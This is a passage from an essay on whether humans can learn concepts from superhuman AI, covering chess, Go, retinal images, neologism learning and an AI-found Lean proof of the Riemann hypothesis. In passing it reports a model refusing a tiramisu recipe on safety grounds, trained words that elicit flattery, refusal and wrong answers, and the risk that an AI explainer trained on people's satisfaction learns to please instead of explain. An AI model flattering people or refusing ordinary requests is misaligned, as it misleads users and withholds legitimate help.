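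Another prototype of the same concept is a middlegame position. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later gives up a pawn by pushing it from in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who saw AlphaZero's solution explained in ordinary terms that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn, and prepares the later push, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The published main line contains no queen sacrifice.

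Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, which fits a lot of good chess. They also built a graph linking the concept to ones people have already labelled. The strongest links they discuss are to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces, both familiar to club players.

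The concept therefore exists as a direction in the network and a set of examples, and nobody has managed to say what the examples have in common. The main evidence that a person can learn it is that one grandmaster went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two of four. A player with a one-in-four chance on each puzzle would solve at least two of four about a quarter of the time.

If the examples share an idea, it seems to be an undiscovered concept, since a grandmaster could follow and explain the individual plans once AlphaZero had shown them. If they don't, the players may have learned several separate tricks, or a more general lesson about AlphaZero's priorities. Schut and colleagues suggest one such lesson, that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another of their puzzles, most players would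 capture with a rook to continue the attack on an exposed king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. A player could learn to consider such moves without learning any of the 13 concepts.

### Work since the study

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the teaching experiment. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the search for concepts on the same system. But Schut and colleagues published their puzzles, so another team could give them to new players, add a control group and some positions where the natural move is right, and use a public engine to mark the answers.

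*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) extended the method to the open-source engine Leela. Schut and colleagues fitted each concept separately, whereas Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder on many pairs of better and worse lines, with part of its dictionary reserved for features that differ between the two. A probe that used the whole dictionary could barely tell the lines apart. Only 58% of the positions it assigned to the better line came from that line, compared with 50% for guessing if the two kinds were equally common.

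That weak result suggests that little may carry over between positions when a method has to find features that work across all of them. The example features Poupart chose seemed to concern piece protection and rook threats, which are familiar ideas. No players took part in the study.

Lomasov and colleagues point out that the AlphaZero study used only ordinary chess. Chess960 positions would be a good further test, because a player who had learned a real concept, and not just typical patterns, should recognise it even in an unfamiliar arrangement.

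The most useful idea for a better teaching experiment comes from *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026). They asked language models to explain why the engine Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a short piece of code that returns "true" for positions reached after the better move and "false" for positions reached after the worse one. They tested each explanation on 24 positions the model had not seen. Eight of these were "nearby negatives", which begin like the better line but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. An explanation's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups (positions from the better line, positions from the worse line, and nearby negatives).

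Most explanations failed. One from Anthropic's model Fable 5 checked only that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted all the examples the model had seen but was also true of every nearby negative example, so it scored zero. Average scores ranged from 3% to 17% across the eight models tested. A direction fitted to one line of AlphaZero's play could fail in the same way, by capturing some incidental feature of the position.

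Press and Golubev had each model propose general motifs and kept those that occurred more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, which raised average scores to between 17% and 30%. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new one 60% of the time, though the margin of error (48% to 71%) includes an even split. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's play, and they don't claim that the motifs reproduce the engine's reasoning.

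Most of the motifs were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops, but a few were stranger. One, from Anthropic's Opus 5, applies when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. The rule is precise enough to run as code, but no player could work out those percentages during a game. To use it, a player would need to sense at a glance that the opponent has few safe moves, and nobody has yet tried to teach that from the motif's examples.

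## Other ways to extend human concepts

Any machine concept that people learn, by whatever method, moves from M−H into the overlap and loosens the limit on interpretability. Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by example because nobody could say what the examples had in common. Other researchers have tried naming machine concepts or turning them into signs a doctor can look for. Go players have learned from superhuman programs without planned lessons.

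### New words for a model's concepts

In February 2025, Hewitt and colleagues argued that people and machines should share new words. They also proposed neologism learning, a way to make such words. A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. Neologism learning adds a word the model has never seen and initially gives it the embedding of an ordinary word. The rest of the model stays frozen.

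Researchers then collect requests that contain the new word, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer." Each request comes with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used the method on Mistral 7B, where an embedding has 4,096 numbers, and minimised

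loss = −log σ(β(r − r₀)) − log σ(β(c − c₀))

Here c is the log probability of the chosen answer, and r is c minus the log probability of the rejected one. The values marked with a zero come from the model before training, β is 0.2, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the new word makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, and the second falls as the chosen answer itself becomes more likely. The model's behaviour is unchanged when a user leaves the new word out.

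Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a step that could teach people something by asking the model what its new word meant. To check the reply, they replaced the new word in a request with the model's description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

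They trained words for seven concepts in Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, and tested them on 100 new questions. In the table, 0% means the answers were no different from the model's usual ones, and 100% means they showed the concept as strongly as the training examples. For example, Gemma's usual answers were about 43 sentences long and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means the answers were about two sentences long.

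| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. The descriptions did nearly as well on average, although nobody had trained Gemma on any description of the words.

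Another model may deserve some of the credit for the long descriptions. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into one prompt. A word that produces flattery can make these answers flattering too, so Gemini could have described the flattery in them even if Gemma had explained nothing. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

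### Synonyms that people would not guess

In an informal early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word they had trained it to associate with single-sentence answers. A few of the synonyms were odd, including "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, though that model had not been trained on the new word. They call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably change a model's behaviour but seem to people to have no connection with it.

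The examples are less alien than the name suggests. The researchers thought "lack" had nothing to do with brevity, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might well give a shorter one. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so the transfer between them may reflect similar training.

Many of the synonyms also seem to come from the word that each embedding started as, so they may reflect that word as much as what the embedding learned. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's top synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Asking for an "accurate" answer already closed 27% of the gap. The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap.

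Plug-in evaluation catches synonyms that have no effect on the model. But it only measures whether a description controls the model, so a machine-only synonym, as "lack" may be, would pass without helping people understand the concept.

### Whether the words reach M−H

All seven concepts in the table were human ones that people chose and could have asked for in English. When Park and colleagues compared their new words with plain instructions, the instructions did about as well for short answers (94.8% against 95.5%) and better for child-friendly ones (85.7% against 69.2%). Using both new words in one request lowered the child-friendliness score to 23.4%, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to build sentences from such words. The model also coined "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily" while describing the child-friendly word. Park and colleagues think these were failed attempts to write the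 new word itself.

Two experiments came closer to concepts that only a machine has. In February 2025, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on Gemma's own scores, using its highest-scored answer as the chosen one and its lowest-scored answer as the rejected one. When asked for an answer that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma produced effusive prose. When asked for the opposite, it refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Gemma often gave its lowest scores to refusals, so the word conveyed something about the model's preferences. The effect was small. By Gemma's own scoring, the "good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the opposite ones averaged 3.2.

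In the later paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "answers that Gemini considers more probable than its usual one", a property with no ordinary name. The model produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word and 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt. So a word can convey a concept that is hard to describe. These figures measure how well the model followed the word, not whether a person could learn what it means.

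In the February paper, Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what they can't yet do alone but could do with help. A new word is useful for concepts in that zone. They give the chess study as an example, since only champions were close enough to understanding AlphaZero's ideas to learn them.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go is a much larger case of people learning from a superhuman machine. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's alternatives. This took 58 billion simulated patterns of play, about 10,000 for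 each move.

The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often chose moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. If the professionals had only been copying each other's published games, they would have played fewer new moves.

The professionals may still have been copying the programs. A player who memorises the opening a program plays most often will score well when a program rates the moves, and those moves will be new to the record of human games. The grandmaster study had the same weakness, because it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. Moves from late in a game, in positions no player could have prepared at home, would better test whether the professionals had learned something general. There is also no control group, since the whole profession got access to the programs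 at roughly the same time.

The grandmasters each saw a dozen or so solutions, while the professionals in the Go study had years of practice and could get feedback on any position they liked. That is probably a better way to acquire an intuition, but it doesn't solve the problem KataGo's developer raised, that a player may come to feel a move is right and still be unable to explain why.

### Sex from a photograph of the eye

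Doctors learned from a network in a way that did produce reasons. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google found that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs showed any difference between the sexes.

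Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, trained a network to tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina. To learn which differences it used, they studied images that highlight the areas affecting its answers, and wrote down 14 guesses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine held up on a second set of photographs, and five of those nine on a third. In those five, men's eyes had longer blood vessels, more junctions, more branches, more vessel coverage in the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the start of the optic nerve.

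The researchers then taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, they did 2.63 standard deviations better.

This evidence is cleaner than the chess study's. The right answer comes from the patient's record, so nobody can score well just by imitating the network. The researchers also confirmed that the features were real before teaching them. In the terms used earlier, these features were undiscovered concepts.

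This doesn't show that the doctors learned the cues the network uses. The five differences are real whether or not the network relies on them, and vessel length, junctions and branches may largely measure the same thing. The network could be using other cues that weren't visible in the highlighted images. One way to test this would be to match photographs on all five features and measure how much the network's accuracy drops.

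### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a person can be certain that a machine's answer is right without understanding it. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

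The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked that the hypothesis was stated properly, that the code ran, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Nobody had to follow the argument to do this, and only the first check depended on human concepts, because number theorists had to agree that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

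The proof's length turned out to be a poor guide to how hard it was to understand. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke, that the real figure is about 60,000, and that Alpöge expects much of that to be unnecessary. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, along with a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked that the 76,000 lines prove the same theorems, so more than 99% of the original was unnecessary.

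Mathematicians have already learned how the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages. The first proves an upper bound on a certain weighted sum over the primes, throughout long intervals of the number line. The second shows that a counterexample to the hypothesis would contradict that bound, and the third completes the proof using a known symmetry. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the bound. This step uses theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and chains about √x of them together for primes up to x. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

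Theta lifts and the other main ingredients of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are human concepts, but people lacked the idea of using them in such long chains, which Claude suggested. That idea looks like a previously undiscovered concept inside an unwieldy argument. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, though Go players had to wait for the end of the game to see whether that move was right.

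Mathematicians have so far made much less progress in explaining why the ceiling holds. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). These remarks date from the first weeks, and work on the proof is moving fast.

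In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's argument shouldn't be called a "proof" until people can share it and gain insight from it. This is partly a dispute about a word. Everybody now knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so any theorem that assumed it is now proved. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that this knowledge doesn't help anyone prove new results.

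In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) proposes an easy way to test whether the people behind a result understand it, which is to see if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. If they can't, Tao would treat the proof as incomplete and not publish it, even if a computer had verified it.

The Riemann proof is an encouraging example for engineers deciding whether to trust a power-grid plan, but its application is narrow. If they could state exactly what "stable" means and get a machine-checked proof that the plan guarantees it, they could adopt the plan without understanding why it works. But the proof would cover only their mathematical model of the grid, and people who understand the grid would still have to judge whether the model matches the real cables and weather. Under Tao's rule, the engineers would instead reject any plan that nobody could explain,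 so the grid would improve only as fast as people learned.

### Whether people can keep up

Machines now produce results faster than anyone can read them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) mentions that Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about fourteen million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about sixteen months, and understanding it would take longer. Tao expects backlogs at every stage, with verified proofs piling up faster than anyone can write readable versions, and readable versions faster than the field can absorb them. The slowest stage is finding a result's best proof and giving it a place in the textbooks, and Tao thinks AI can speed up that stage the least.

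The small number of people able to learn new concepts is a separate bottleneck, since a concept just beyond an expert's understanding may be far beyond everyone else's. Schut and colleagues recruited four of the strongest chess players in the world, and few others play at that level. The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, as the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine*, so only specialists can begin to study it.

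Guide Labs counts about 100,000 unnamed concepts in Steerling-8B. If each took one person an hour to learn, learning them all would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, so fifty people could do it in a year. The hour is a guess, and many of the concepts may turn out to be familiar, but their number alone doesn't make the task hopeless.

Dividing the work creates its own difficulty, because one decision may use several concepts at once. Suppose people have learned a share q of a model's concepts, and a decision depends on k of them, picked independently. The chance that people know all k is

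q^k

If a model uses five concepts and half of all its concepts have been learned, the chance that all five have been learned is about 3%. With 90% learned, it is 59%. The five experts who know these concepts would also have to work out together how the model combined them. It would make sense to start with the concepts that most often change a model's decisions. Developers can estimate how often each one does by removing it and counting how many answers change.

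The model may also be out of date before people finish learning its concepts. Concepts that reflect the world, such as the pattern of blood vessels in a man's eye, should still be useful with the next model, but people would have to relearn those that reflect one network's peculiarities. It is hard to tell in advance which kind a concept is.

### AI systems as explainers

Hubinger hoped that AI systems would help people interpret stronger ones, and they already do. AI helped shorten the Riemann proof and write Rubinstein's guide to it, and language models label most sparse-autoencoder features. If explanations are scarce because people are slow to produce them, AI explainers are the obvious remedy.

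An AI can safely shorten a Lean proof because a computer checks that the short version proves the same theorem. Explanations in words have no such check. ARC's reporter, trained on people's answers, could learn to tell people what they would believe anyway, and an explainer trained on whether people feel satisfied could learn to satisfy them rather than explain accurately. People's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they understand. In the clicking study of six vision models, people were most confident in their descriptions of the model whose features they understood least.

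Tao makes the related point that polish can make a proof easy to read but hard to learn from. Human authors leave signs of struggle, such as an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An AI-polished proof may present the hard steps as smoothly as the routine ones. He adds that current AI tools often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea, though they will probably improve.

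An AI's judgment that an explanation is clear can't replace a person's. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that AI and human proofs cite. Two AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as an AI proof resembled a human one, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on more complex theorems. This suggests that AI systems share habits that people lack, though citing different results doesn't make a proof harder to follow.

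An explainer must also have a concept before it can explain it. If the concept is in M−H, anyone relying on the explanation has to consider what other M−H concepts the explainer has. Using one AI to explain another therefore solves the problem only where people can test the explanation without trusting the explainer. Plug-in evaluation provides such a test for a description's effect on a model, and Press and Golubev did the same for chess by testing explanations on positions the model hadn't seen.

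The most direct test of understanding would use people. One group would study the AI's explanation of a concept, another would study an equally fluent explanation of something irrelevant, and both would then predict what the model does in new cases. If the first group predicted better, the explanation would have taught them something, whatever the explainer's motives. The test needs new cases where the concept matters and the model's decision can be observed safely. Chess and eye photographs provide many such cases, but the grid engineers have few, and they most need to predict what the model does in rare emergencies.
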